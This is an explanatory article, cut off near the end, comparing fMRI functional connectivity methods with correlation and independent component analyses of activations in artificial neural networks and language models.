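# Brain functional connectivity and the activations of artificial neural networks: what carries over and what does not

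## What do brain connectivity studies measure, and what is recorded from an artificial network?

Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of two parts of a brain rises and falls together. Neuroscientists mostly compute it from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, and use it to group regions that are consistently active together into networks. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, each with a level of activity, called its activation, that changes with the input. Since about 2022, and mostly since 2025, researchers have applied neuroscientists' connectivity calculations to these activations, mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

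Recordings from brains and from artificial networks both give a table of numbers, and the two tables look similar. But they are produced in very different ways, and a reader needs to understand both to judge the results of calculations borrowed from brain studies.

### What the scanner records

fMRI does not record neurons directly. When the neurons at some point in the brain work harder, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. Haemoglobin, the iron-bearing molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has slightly different magnetic properties with and without its oxygen, and a scanner can pick up the difference. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD signal. It comes as one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue that can stand for a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. Whatever those cells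 do separately, the data hold only their pooled effect on the blood.

The scanner repeats the measurement, typically every few seconds (Friston, 2009, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*), so each point in the brain gets its own time series. Together, the series form a table with one row for each time point and one column for each voxel. *Resting-state fMRI*, a lecture at the US National Institute of Mental Health (Gonzalez-Castillo, 2026), describes a dataset of 15-minute scans with an image every 1.4 seconds, which gives about 640 rows per scan. The table can have tens of thousands of columns; another study in the same lecture used 59,412 points on the surface of the cortex.

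Neighbouring rows of the table contain much of the same information because the BOLD response to a burst of neural activity is slow. It typically peaks after about four seconds and lasts several seconds, so two bursts half a second apart leave nearly the same trace as one larger burst. The shape of the response also differs between regions, so one region can become active before another but peak after it in the scan. Friston discusses this problem at length because some methods infer cause and effect from the order of events.

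How closely the blood signal follows neural activity is still unsettled. Gonzalez-Castillo cites a 2016 study by Ma and colleagues, who could model the blood signal of resting brains from the activity of excitatory neurons. But *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, published by Epp, Castrillón and colleagues in December 2025, reports that the signal can move in the opposite direction to the tissue's use of oxygen. The BOLD signal is therefore a usable proxy for neural activity, but its quality may vary from one part of the brain to another.

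### From columns to a network

To get from the table to a statement about connectivity, a researcher takes two columns and checks whether they move together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two voxels *x* and *y*, recorded at *T* time points, it is

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

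where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two columns. The top of the fraction is large and positive if both voxels tend to sit above their own averages at the same moments and below them at the same moments. The bottom rescales the result so that it always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose two voxels are measured for four images. The first voxel's values are 101, 103, 102 and 98, and the second's are 50, 53, 51 and 46. Their averages are 101 and 50, so the deviations are 0, 2, 1, −3 and 0, 3, 1, −4. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 19. The squared deviations add up to 14 and 26, and the square root of 14 × 26 is about 19.1. Dividing 19 by this square root gives an *r* of just over 0.99. The voxels' different baselines and the different sizes of their swings don't affect *r*. Shuffling the four images in the same way for both voxels doesn't change it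 either.

Repeating this for every pair of columns gives a square matrix of correlations. Researchers often average the voxels into a few hundred regions first. Many then discard the weak correlations and treat the strong ones as the links of a graph.

What the person in the scanner is doing affects what the correlations can reflect. In a task recording, the experimenter shows stimuli or gives instructions and compares the responses. A localizer is a contrast between two kinds of stimuli, used to find regions that respond more to one of them. Two regions may correlate during a task merely because the same stimulus drives both. Neuroscientists call that part of the correlation "signal correlation" and the part that remains when the stimulus stays the same "noise correlation". In a resting-state recording, there is no task, and the researcher correlates whatever fluctuations occur. The instruction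 in Gonzalez-Castillo's lecture is “Try not to move, remain awake and let your mind wander freely”.

### Wiring, correlation and influence

"Connectivity" is a bit misleading here, because a correlation is not a connection. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, distinguishes three meanings of the term and traces the distinction to Friston (1994), in *Functional and effective connectivity in neuroimaging*.

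Structural connectivity is the brain's physical wiring, made up of synapses between neurons and, on a larger scale, bundles of nerve fibres between regions. It is sparse, has a direction, and stays fairly stable over seconds to minutes. In living people, researchers estimate it roughly with diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along the fibres. *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*, a review of these methods, lists false positives and false negatives among the long-range pathways, and problems wherever fibres cross inside a voxel.

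Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two regions, whether or not a fibre joins them. It can change within a fraction of a second. Its matrix is symmetric because the correlation of *x* with *y* is the same as that of *y* with *x*. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one element on another, and its matrix is generally not symmetric.

Suppose regions A and B both receive fibres from a third region, C, but no pathway runs between A and B. Activity in C will make activity in A and B rise and fall together, so their functional connectivity may well be high. Their direct structural connectivity is zero, and so is their effective connectivity, because stimulating A has no effect on B.

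Stimulation is the most direct way to find effective connectivity. Sporns describes an experiment in which researchers applied magnetic pulses to the scalp while recording the brain's electrical activity, and found that cortical influence spread much less far in non-REM sleep than in waking. Other methods infer influence from recordings alone. Granger causal modelling tests whether past values of one signal help to predict another. Dynamic causal modelling combines a model of unobserved neural activity with a model of how that activity changes the blood, and fits both to the scan.

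Friston, who favours the second approach, describes how David and colleagues tested both on rats with a form of epilepsy. Seizures in these rats are known to start in the somatosensory cortex, and the team had electrical recordings to check their results against. The timing of the blood response differed enormously between regions, and the team could identify the true source of the seizures from the fMRI data only when they modelled that response properly. So even a method designed to find causes can fail on a blurred recording, and plain correlation is not designed to find them. Reid, Headley and colleagues, in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, say that statistical associations are probably a good starting point for estimating interactions in the brain, but that only some of the methods are explicitly designed to infer causes.

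### From two motor regions to whole-brain networks

Friston's definitions date from 1994, a year before the finding that usually opens histories of resting-state research. In *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain*, Biswal, Yetkin and colleagues (1995) first located the regions that become active when a person moves a hand. They then took 512 images at rest, one every 250 milliseconds, and found that slow fluctuations in these regions were correlated with each other and with those in several other regions tied to movement. According to Andy's Brain Book's *History of Functional Connectivity*, they made the resting map by using the left motor cortex as a "seed" and correlating its signal with that of every other voxel. The resting map overlapped heavily with the map from the movement task.

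The recording lasted just over two minutes, and the fluctuations were slower than one cycle in ten seconds, so it captured a dozen or so cycles at most. The result mattered because the general pattern held up well in later, larger datasets.

Much of Gonzalez-Castillo's lecture is about brain networks found in resting-state scans. In 2001 Raichle and colleagues proposed that the brain has a default mode of activity, which it suspends during goal-directed behaviour. In 2003 Greicius and colleagues found a matching network in resting-state scans, now called the default mode network, and suggested that it retrieves and manipulates memories. From 2004 researchers also used independent component analysis, which finds networks without a seed region by splitting the recorded signals into components that are as statistically independent as possible. In 2009 Smith and colleagues concluded that the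 networks the brain uses in action are also active at rest. In 2011 Yeo and colleagues clustered resting-state data from 1,000 people into a coarse set of 7 networks and a finer set of 17, which became standard reference maps.

What a functional connectivity map shows depends partly on the resolution of the analysis. *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, an April 2026 preprint by Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues, reports chains of small, separate patches with correlated activity in each of 27 people who had been scanned for many hours. In most cases the chains vanished when the team first averaged the data across a group. This doesn't make the large networks illusory, and the chains fit inside them. But every functional network is defined at some level of detail, and researchers largely set that level when they average the data, before they compute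 any correlations.

### The same table for an artificial network

Researchers don't need a scanner to record from an artificial network, because the computer already calculates every activation as a number and can save it exactly. *Functional Network* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) is an early paper that explicitly applies the brain method to deep networks, which have several layers of units, called hidden layers, between input and output. The networks in the study were small image classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or small colour photographs. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function.

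Zhang and colleagues fed *m* images through the trained network and recorded the output of each of its *n* hidden neurons for every image, producing a table with *m* rows and *n* columns. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of columns and took its absolute value, so that a correlation of −0.9 counts as just as strong a link as one of 0.9. They kept the strongest links, along with enough others to keep the graph connected, and discarded the rest.

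Zhang and colleagues used correlations because the weights, which are the network's wiring, join only neighbouring layers and don't show how the network behaves on a given dataset. Correlations can link any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer or several layers apart, and they change with the images. Zhang and colleagues justify borrowing the method partly by resemblances between deep networks and brains, but the calculation doesn't depend on any resemblance and would work just as well on other data, such as share prices.

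The cut-off is a weakness carried over with the method. Zhang and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to choose how many links to keep. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) object that a different cut-off can give a markedly different graph, so they analyse the correlations across all cut-offs. They also match the network's weights to the white-matter fibres that diffusion imaging traces, and its correlated activations to what fMRI measures.

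### What there is to record in a language model

Researchers can record several things from a large language model, and the choice changes what the columns are. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in turn then computes an adjustment to that vector and adds it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token has its own, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token.

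Each layer has two main parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring information from other tokens (in most chat models, only earlier ones) into the vector of the current token. The other part is a feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, write it as

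$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2$$

Here **x** is the vector that enters the block. The matrix **W**₁ maps it to a longer vector, often with four times as many entries. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry separately, and **W**₂ maps the result back to the original number of entries. The **b** terms are constants learned in training.

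An MLP neuron, in the usual sense, is one number in the widened middle stage, after σ. A residual-stream coordinate is one number in the running vector. An attention head outputs a whole vector, so a researcher who wants a single column for the head must first reduce each vector to one number, such as its length. A sparse feature is a pattern across many units that a second, separately trained network extracts from the activations. Any of these can serve as a "unit", and studies do not always use the word "neuron" for the same one.

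Liu and colleagues, for example, call their columns neurons, but they record the output of the whole block, after **W**₂. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that output has 768 numbers in each layer, while the middle stage has 3,072. Each of the 768 is a weighted sum of all 3,072 MLP neurons, plus a constant. It is therefore a pooled signal, somewhat like a voxel, except that a voxel pools neighbouring cells, while here the learned weights determine how the neurons are combined.

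The researcher also has to decide what each row represents. An image classifier gives one row per image, but a language model gives one row per token, so a text of 300 tokens gives 300 rows unless the researcher averages them or keeps only the last. Liu and colleagues treat the sequence of activations through a text as the counterpart of an fMRI time series. The rows are ordered, and because of attention each one depends on earlier tokens. But nothing happens in the model between inputs, so there is no resting recording in the ordinary sense. There is also no measurement noise, because the same text produces the same numbers each time, apart from rounding.

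The translation that these studies use, mostly without laying it out in full, comes to this:

| Brain imaging | Artificial network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Unit (MLP neuron, residual-stream coordinate, attention head or sparse feature) | A voxel pools a million or so cells; the value of a unit is exact |
| Time point | Input, or token within a text | Blood flow blurs successive images together; separate inputs leave no trace on each other |
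| Subject | Trained model, or text sample | Different text samples pass through one and the same model |
| Nerve fibres | Weights | Diffusion imaging estimates the fibres; the weights are on file |
| Lesion | Ablation: switching off or replacing chosen units | An ablation is reversible and affects exactly the units chosen |

The comparison in the row for subjects is somewhat questionable. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues stacked the activations from 100 text samples, as imagers stack the scans of many people, to find patterns that hold across the group. But the 100 samples all came from one model, whereas scans of 100 people come from 100 different brains. Recurrence across the texts is therefore evidence that a pattern is stable across inputs, but not that another model would have it.

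None of this prevents the same calculation from being done on an artificial network. The Pearson formula requires two columns of equal length, each with some variation. A unit that outputs zero on every input has no defined correlation with any other unit, because the formula's denominator is then zero. The number of pairs is also manageable. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, which makes about 680 million pairs, compared with about 1.8 billion for 59,412 points on the cortex.

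The meaning of these correlations is unsettled, even in the brain, where researchers use them as evidence about neural activity and wiring they cannot observe directly. Thirty years after Biswal's scans, Gonzalez-Castillo still lists memory consolidation, changes in alertness and conscious thought among the candidate explanations for resting fluctuations. In an artificial network, researchers can read all the weights and activations, and they also choose the inputs that make the units vary. Two MLP neurons might correlate at 0.8 on news articles and hardly at all on computer code, even though the weights are the same.

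## What does a correlation between two artificial units mean?

Activity in two brain regions can correlate for many reasons. Both may respond to the same sound, one may send fibres to the other, or a spontaneous fluctuation may pass through both. Other reasons have little to do with neurons: breathing changes the blood signal over wide areas, a small head movement disturbs many voxels at once, and the scanner adds noise. Most of these causes are absent from an artificial network, so a correlation between two of its units has fewer possible explanations, and the mathematics behind it is simple enough to follow in full.

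### Signal correlation and noise correlation

Ordinary functional connectivity does not separate the causes of a correlation. *Dynamic reconfiguration of the default mode network during narrative comprehension* (Simony, Honey and colleagues, 2016) treats the signal in each voxel as the sum of stimulus-locked responses, intrinsic neural activity unrelated to the stimulus, and non-neuronal noise.

Researchers who record single neurons can separate some of the causes of a correlation by showing the same stimulus many times. In *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels*, the stimuli were 72 drifting striped patterns. Averaging a neuron's responses to each pattern gives a list of 72 numbers, and the signal correlation of two neurons is the Pearson correlation of their lists. The researchers then subtracted these averages from the individual responses and correlated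 the remainders to get the noise correlation. According to *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings*, noise correlation can reflect changes in activity across a whole population of neurons, or the wiring between neurons.

Signal and noise add up neatly if we work with covariance, which is the average product of two units' deviations from their means (the Pearson correlation before rescaling). Write $a_i$ for the activity of unit *i*, $s$ for the stimulus and $\bar a_i(s)$ for the unit's average response to that stimulus. Then

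$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar a_i(s),\,\bar a_j(s)\big)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j\mid s)\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

The noise term is the covariance that remains while the stimulus stays the same, averaged over all the stimuli.

In a trained artificial network, each activation is a fixed function of the input, so every remainder is zero and the noise term vanishes. All functional connectivity in such a network is signal correlation. (Strictly, it is the noise covariance that is zero; the noise correlation is undefined.)

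Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, makes activations vary for the same input, but engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Language models usually pick each new token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so two answers to one question can differ. This randomness affects the activations only by changing the text, and the same preceding text produces the same activations.

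A researcher can also create what looks like noise correlation by defining the stimulus too narrowly. Suppose she collects every occurrence of the word "bank" and treats the word as the stimulus. The activations will differ from one occurrence to the next, and the differences will correlate between units. The earlier text causes these differences, and it is part of the model's input, so the correlation is still signal correlation.

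In brains the two kinds of correlation are related. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* reports that in the visual cortex of awake monkeys, pairs of neurons with similar responses to stimuli also tended to fluctuate together spontaneously. Spontaneous activity can therefore give a neuroscientist a second, partly separate clue that two neurons belong together, but an artificial network doesn't provide this clue.

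### The weights and the data

Take a layer without a nonlinear function, so that its output is $h = Wx$. Here *x* is the vector of inputs and each row of *W* holds the weights of one unit. Let μ be the average input over the dataset and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The average output is *W*μ, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Wx-W\mu)(Wx-W\mu)^\top\big]=W\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big]\,W^\top=W\Sigma W^\top$$

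*W* can move outside the average because it is the same for every input. For two units with weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, the correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{w_i^\top\Sigma\,w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top\Sigma\,w_i}\;\sqrt{w_j^\top\Sigma\,w_j}}$$

Training sets the weights. Whoever runs the analysis sets Σ by choosing the dataset.

A small example shows how much Σ matters. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Unit A outputs $x_1$, unit B outputs $x_2$, and unit C outputs $x_1 + x_2$. The correlation between A and B is then ρ. The covariance of A and C is 1 + ρ and the variance of C is 2 + 2ρ, so their correlation is $(1+\rho)/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$.

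| Pair of units | Inputs uncorrelated (ρ = 0) | Inputs correlated (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The weights are identical in both columns. A and B share no input and are not connected to each other, yet on the second dataset they correlate at 0.8. If a researcher keeps only correlations above 0.5, the first dataset gives a chain with C in the middle and the second gives a triangle.

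Real layers apply a nonlinear function, and then there is usually no formula this simple for the correlation. The weights and the data still determine it, but it can depend on the whole distribution of the inputs, including the average μ, which dropped out above. For instance, if a unit outputs zero for every negative sum, a shift in the average input can make it output zero on most of a dataset.

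Songdechakraiwut and Wu in effect tested this on small image classifiers. For each of several training methods, they trained 20 networks and fed each one a single class of image at a time (only zeros, only ones and so on). This gave 200 correlation matrices for each method, ten from each network, and each network's weights were the same for all ten of its matrices. They then sorted the matrices into ten clusters without using the class labels and scored the result by purity, the share of matrices that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

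The paper's best methods compare the overall shape of the correlation graphs, and these mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.6. Those scores clearly beat chance, although the paper's figure of 0.1 for random clustering is too low. Purity is the fraction of items that belong to the most common class in their cluster, so random clusters of 20 would score about 0.2. Comparing the matrices entry by entry did not clearly beat chance, probably because neuron 17 in one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another.

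In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) divide the data more finely. For each class, they compute one matrix from the images that a network classifies correctly and another from the images it gets wrong, and they use the differences to decide which units to remove. Their measure, which they call "artificial functional connectivity", depends on both the network and the chosen images, so a claim that two units are functionally connected is incomplete unless it names the dataset.

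### The nearest brain measures

Functional connectivity in a brain depends much less on what the person is seeing or hearing than a correlation between two artificial units depends on the network's input. Simony and colleagues scanned people at rest, people listening to a seven-minute story, and people listening to the same story with its paragraphs or its words in scrambled order. They correlated a seed region in the default mode network with the rest of the brain. The resulting map was nearly the same in all four conditions, so most of the correlation it showed had little to do with the story.

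Inter-subject functional correlation (ISFC) was introduced to isolate the activity that the story drives. It correlates region A in one listener with region B in the average of all the other listeners. Spontaneous fluctuations, breathing and head movements are unrelated across people, so they contribute nothing on average, and the remaining correlation comes from activity that the shared story drives in both regions. With ISFC, the correlation map was empty at rest and for scrambled words, and the default mode network appeared only for the scrambled paragraphs and the intact story. A classifier distinguished the four conditions with 80% accuracy using ISFC and 37% using ordinary functional connectivity, compared with 25% for guessing.

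Researchers who record single neurons use a similar method. *Neural populations within macaque early vestibular pathways* describes pairing one neuron's response in one trial with another neuron's response in a different trial, which removes the noise correlation and leaves the signal correlation.

ISFC misses responses that are locked to the stimulus but specific to one person. To capture these, Simony and colleagues suggest playing the same stimulus to the same person twice and correlating region A in one playing with region B in the other. In an artificial network, the second pass is identical to the first, so this calculation returns exactly the ordinary correlation matrix. The functional connectivity of a model is therefore the counterpart of ISFC, and a study that compares it with a resting-state map of the brain is comparing two different quantities.

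*Model connectivity*, a 2023 preprint by Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues, describes a stricter measure from Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley. It uses encoding models, which are regressions that predict the activity at one point of the brain from features of the stimulus. Two points count as connected if their regressions have similar weights, meaning that they respond to the same features.

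Eleven people listened to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. For each person, the team used ten stories, about two hours in all, to fit the regressions and another story, played twice, to test them. The features described the sound of the speech and the meaning of the words, but the team used only the weights for meaning to build its networks. They averaged these weights over nine of the listeners at each of 20,484 points on the cortex, measured the distance between the weights for every pair of points, and clustered the points into networks. For comparison, they clustered the same points by ordinary functional connectivity, using the averaged brain signals.

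The team chose 12 networks for model connectivity and 14 for functional connectivity. Of the 12 model connectivity networks, 11 significantly predicted brain activity in at least seven of the nine listeners, and the twelfth contained the areas that did not reliably respond to the meaning of the stories. Only 6 of the 14 functional connectivity networks met the same criterion. The functional connectivity networks also partly reflected recording quality. Signal steadiness varies across the cortex, and the map of that steadiness correlated at 0.63 with the average steadiness of the functional connectivity networks, compared with 0.08 for the model connectivity networks.

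The count of networks that passed is somewhat unfair to functional connectivity, because Meschke and colleagues scored both methods with the weights for meaning, which they had used to build the model connectivity networks. One of the functional connectivity networks that failed appears to cover early auditory cortex, which is surely active while a person listens to a story. The finding about signal quality is harder to dismiss. When the team randomly rotated the functional connectivity map around the cortex, the rotated map almost never matched the steadiness of the signal as well as the real map did.

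Unlike functional connectivity and ISFC, model connectivity can distinguish units that respond to the same thing from units that respond to different things that often occur together, at least as long as the inputs are not so strongly correlated that the regression can't separate them. In the three-unit example, regressing each unit on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives weights of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The distance between the weights of A and B is about 1.41 whether the inputs correlate at 0 or at 0.8. But model connectivity only covers features that the researcher thought to include, and in a nonlinear network the best-fitting weights would shift somewhat with the data.

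### Very large activations

In transformers, a few extreme values called massive activations can dominate these calculations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every trained model examined so far, a handful of coordinates in the running vector reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. This happens at a single token position, usually the start of the text, and the values hardly change from one text to another. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, an older category that applies to a whole coordinate rather than a single token position.

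A coordinate's baseline and scale don't affect its Pearson correlation with another coordinate, but a few extreme values can. Suppose two residual-stream coordinates are independent with a variance of 1, except that both take the value 100 on the first token of every 300-token text. Over all the tokens, they correlate at about 0.97. Without the first tokens, the correlation is zero. The first tokens would barely affect Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

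Cosine similarity resembles the Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract each unit's average first, so it can be high even when two units are independent. For example, if two independent units each have an average activation of 10 and a variance of 1, their Pearson correlation is zero but their cosine similarity is about 0.99. Illeperuma and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is insensitive to scale, but the Pearson correlation is too.

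The best-known warning about this concerns the rows of the table. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared pairs of tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors in four early transformers with 768 coordinates each. One to five "rogue" coordinates often dominated the result. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of the average similarity. When they removed one coordinate from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. So the rogue coordinates largely determined which tokens looked alike, in addition to raising the similarities overall.

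Standardising each coordinate to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 brought the similarities closer to human judgments of which words are alike. But how much standardising changes the similarities varies a lot. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), the rank correlation between similarities before and after standardising was above 0.85 in nearly every case, but only 0.65 for Meta's LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences. Standardising doesn't change Pearson correlations between units, because calculating them already includes this rescaling.

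### Comparison with the global signal

Brain imagers have a comparable problem with the global signal, the average signal across all voxels at each time point. Breathing, for example, can make the signal in much of the brain rise and fall together, which raises correlations almost everywhere. A common remedy is to regress the global signal out of every voxel and correlate what is left.

Subtracting the global signal can itself create correlations. Suppose a brain has just two networks of equal size. Each network's activity is the sum of its own fluctuation and one that both share, and all three fluctuations are independent and equally strong. The networks then correlate at 0.5. The global signal contains the shared fluctuation plus half of each network's own, so subtracting it leaves one network's activity as the exact negative of the other's. Their correlation is now −1, even though their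 own fluctuations are independent. The effect is less extreme in real brains, but Simony and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the negative correlations between the default mode network and attention regions reflect real opposition or differences that this procedure has amplified.

Massive activations and the global signal are both strong influences that can hide finer structure, but removing them has different effects. Dropping an outlier coordinate from the table leaves the correlations between the other coordinates unchanged. Dropping the first token can change every correlation, but it doesn't force any of them below zero. Regressing out the global signal changes every column. If a researcher subtracted the average over all units from each token's activations, the same arithmetic would apply as in the brain. Layer normalisation does something much like this in some transformers,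 including GPT-2, by subtracting the average of a token's vector before the vector enters each attention or feedforward block.

The source of massive activations is also easier to find. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and feedforward weights of one layer. There is growing evidence that they are useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outliers reappeared inside that channel, even though it should have made them unnecessary. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that as language models train, the rise of massive activations closely follows the models' accuracy on inputs with small, deliberate changes. Still, massive activations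 may not be indispensable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another team trained without the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm.

Deleting a column from the table does not affect the model, but setting the same coordinate to zero while the model runs may. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work in which removing massive activations made models worse. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A coordinate's contribution to a similarity score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

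## Do language models have overlapping functional networks?

A correlation matrix compares units two at a time, but most claims about brains concern larger groups, such as the default mode network. Researchers need a rule for grouping regions, and that rule often determines in advance whether a region can belong to several groups. Small language models, at least, contain groups of units that vary together and recur from text to text. It is harder to say whether these groups overlap, because the answer depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a unit.

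### From separate networks to shared regions

The standard 7-network and 17-network maps are hard partitions, in which every point on the cortex belongs to exactly one network. In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) clustered the points by their patterns of correlation and assigned each one to the network it fitted best, even if it fitted another almost equally well.

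Theories have incorporated borders like these. For example, one theory attributes cognitive control to two networks, the frontoparietal and the cingulo-opercular, that share no regions. Cookson and D'Esposito (2022), in *Evaluating the reliability, validity, and utility of overlapping networks*, suspected that this separation might come from researchers having defined the two networks with methods that did not allow overlap.

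Cookson and D'Esposito tested this on resting-state scans of 200 people, using a mixed-membership algorithm that Najafi and colleagues had earlier introduced to brain imaging. The algorithm treats the brain as a graph and gives each region a weight for each network, and a region's weights add up to about 1. When the algorithm was set to find seven networks, only 263 of the 937 regions belonged to a single network. The others belonged to two, three or four. The right precuneus, for instance, had weights of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.21 in three networks. Nearly all of the 16 regions in the theory of cognitive control belonged to more than one network, and some networks contained regions from both of the supposedly separate systems.

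Cookson and D'Esposito counted any weight above zero as membership, so their figure for overlap is on the high side. The networks look reliable, though. The team ran the algorithm on two separate groups of 100 people and compared the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared regions divided by the combined size of the two networks. The seven matched pairs scored between 0.77 and 0.93. Some evidence also suggests that algorithms of this general kind don't find overlap where there is none. *Multimodal measures of spontaneous brain activity reveal both common and divergent patterns* describes overlapping cortical networks that appeared in individuals as well as in group averages, while separate networks in simulated data came out as separate.

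### How independent component analysis works

Independent component analysis (ICA) also allows overlap. It assumes that each recorded signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden signals, called sources, that vary independently of one another. Turn the table of activations on its side, so that each row of *X* holds the values of one unit and each column holds one token. Then

$$X = AS$$

Each row of *S* is the time course of one source. Each column of the mixing matrix *A* is a "network", which lists the weights for how strongly every unit carries one source. A unit with large weights in three columns belongs to three networks.

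The researcher has only *X* and must work out both *A* and *S*. A tiny example shows how this is possible. Take two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two units that record

$$x_1=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad x_2=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

FastICA, the version that Liu and colleagues used on language models, starts by subtracting each unit's average and then "whitening" the data. If *V* holds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and *E* its eigenvalues, the whitened data are

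$$Z = E^{-1/2}\,V^{-1}\,(X-\bar X)$$

The rows of *Z* are uncorrelated with each other and each has a variance of 1. A researcher who wants only ten components keeps the ten directions with the most variance. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are already uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so they need no whitening. Yet they are not independent, because whenever $x_1$ is 0, $x_2$ must be either $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. Whitening recovers the independent components except for an unknown rotation.

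To find the rotation, FastICA uses the fact that a mixture of independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) than its ingredients do. The average fourth power is a simple way to see this. It is 1 for each source in the example, 2 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 3 for a Gaussian with the same variance. The algorithm therefore looks for a direction *w* along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. It starts with a guess and repeatedly applies

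$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\{z\,g(w^\top z)\}-\mathbb{E}\{g'(w^\top z)\}\,w$$

rescaling *w* to length 1 each time, until it stops changing. Here *g* is the derivative of the function that measures non-Gaussianity. Liu and colleagues list a logarithm of a hyperbolic cosine as one option, which reacts less violently to extreme values than a fourth power would. For several components, the algorithm also keeps the directions perpendicular. In the example, it ends up with $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, which is $s_1$, and $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$, which is $s_2$. If the sources were themselves Gaussian, every rotation would look equally good and ICA could not choose between them.

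The algorithm then infers *A*. Almost every unit has some weight in every column, so the researcher keeps only the units whose weight is above a chosen cut-off. The size of each network and the number of units it shares with others depend on this cut-off.

Brain imagers often use a variant called spatial ICA, which requires the maps to be independent across voxels rather than the time courses to be independent over time. This limits overlap between maps. If two independent maps each include 2% of all voxels, they should share about 2% of 2%, or one voxel in 2,500. This may partly explain why, as Cookson and D'Esposito note, ICA maps of fMRI data usually overlap very little.

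### Ten templates in three language models

Liu and colleagues applied FastICA to GPT-2 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion parameters) and ChatGLM3-6B-base (about 6 billion). The texts were news articles, encyclopaedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. The team pooled 100 samples from each dataset and extracted ten networks to serve as templates. Then they took another 100 samples, ran ICA on each separately, and looked for networks that resembled the templates.

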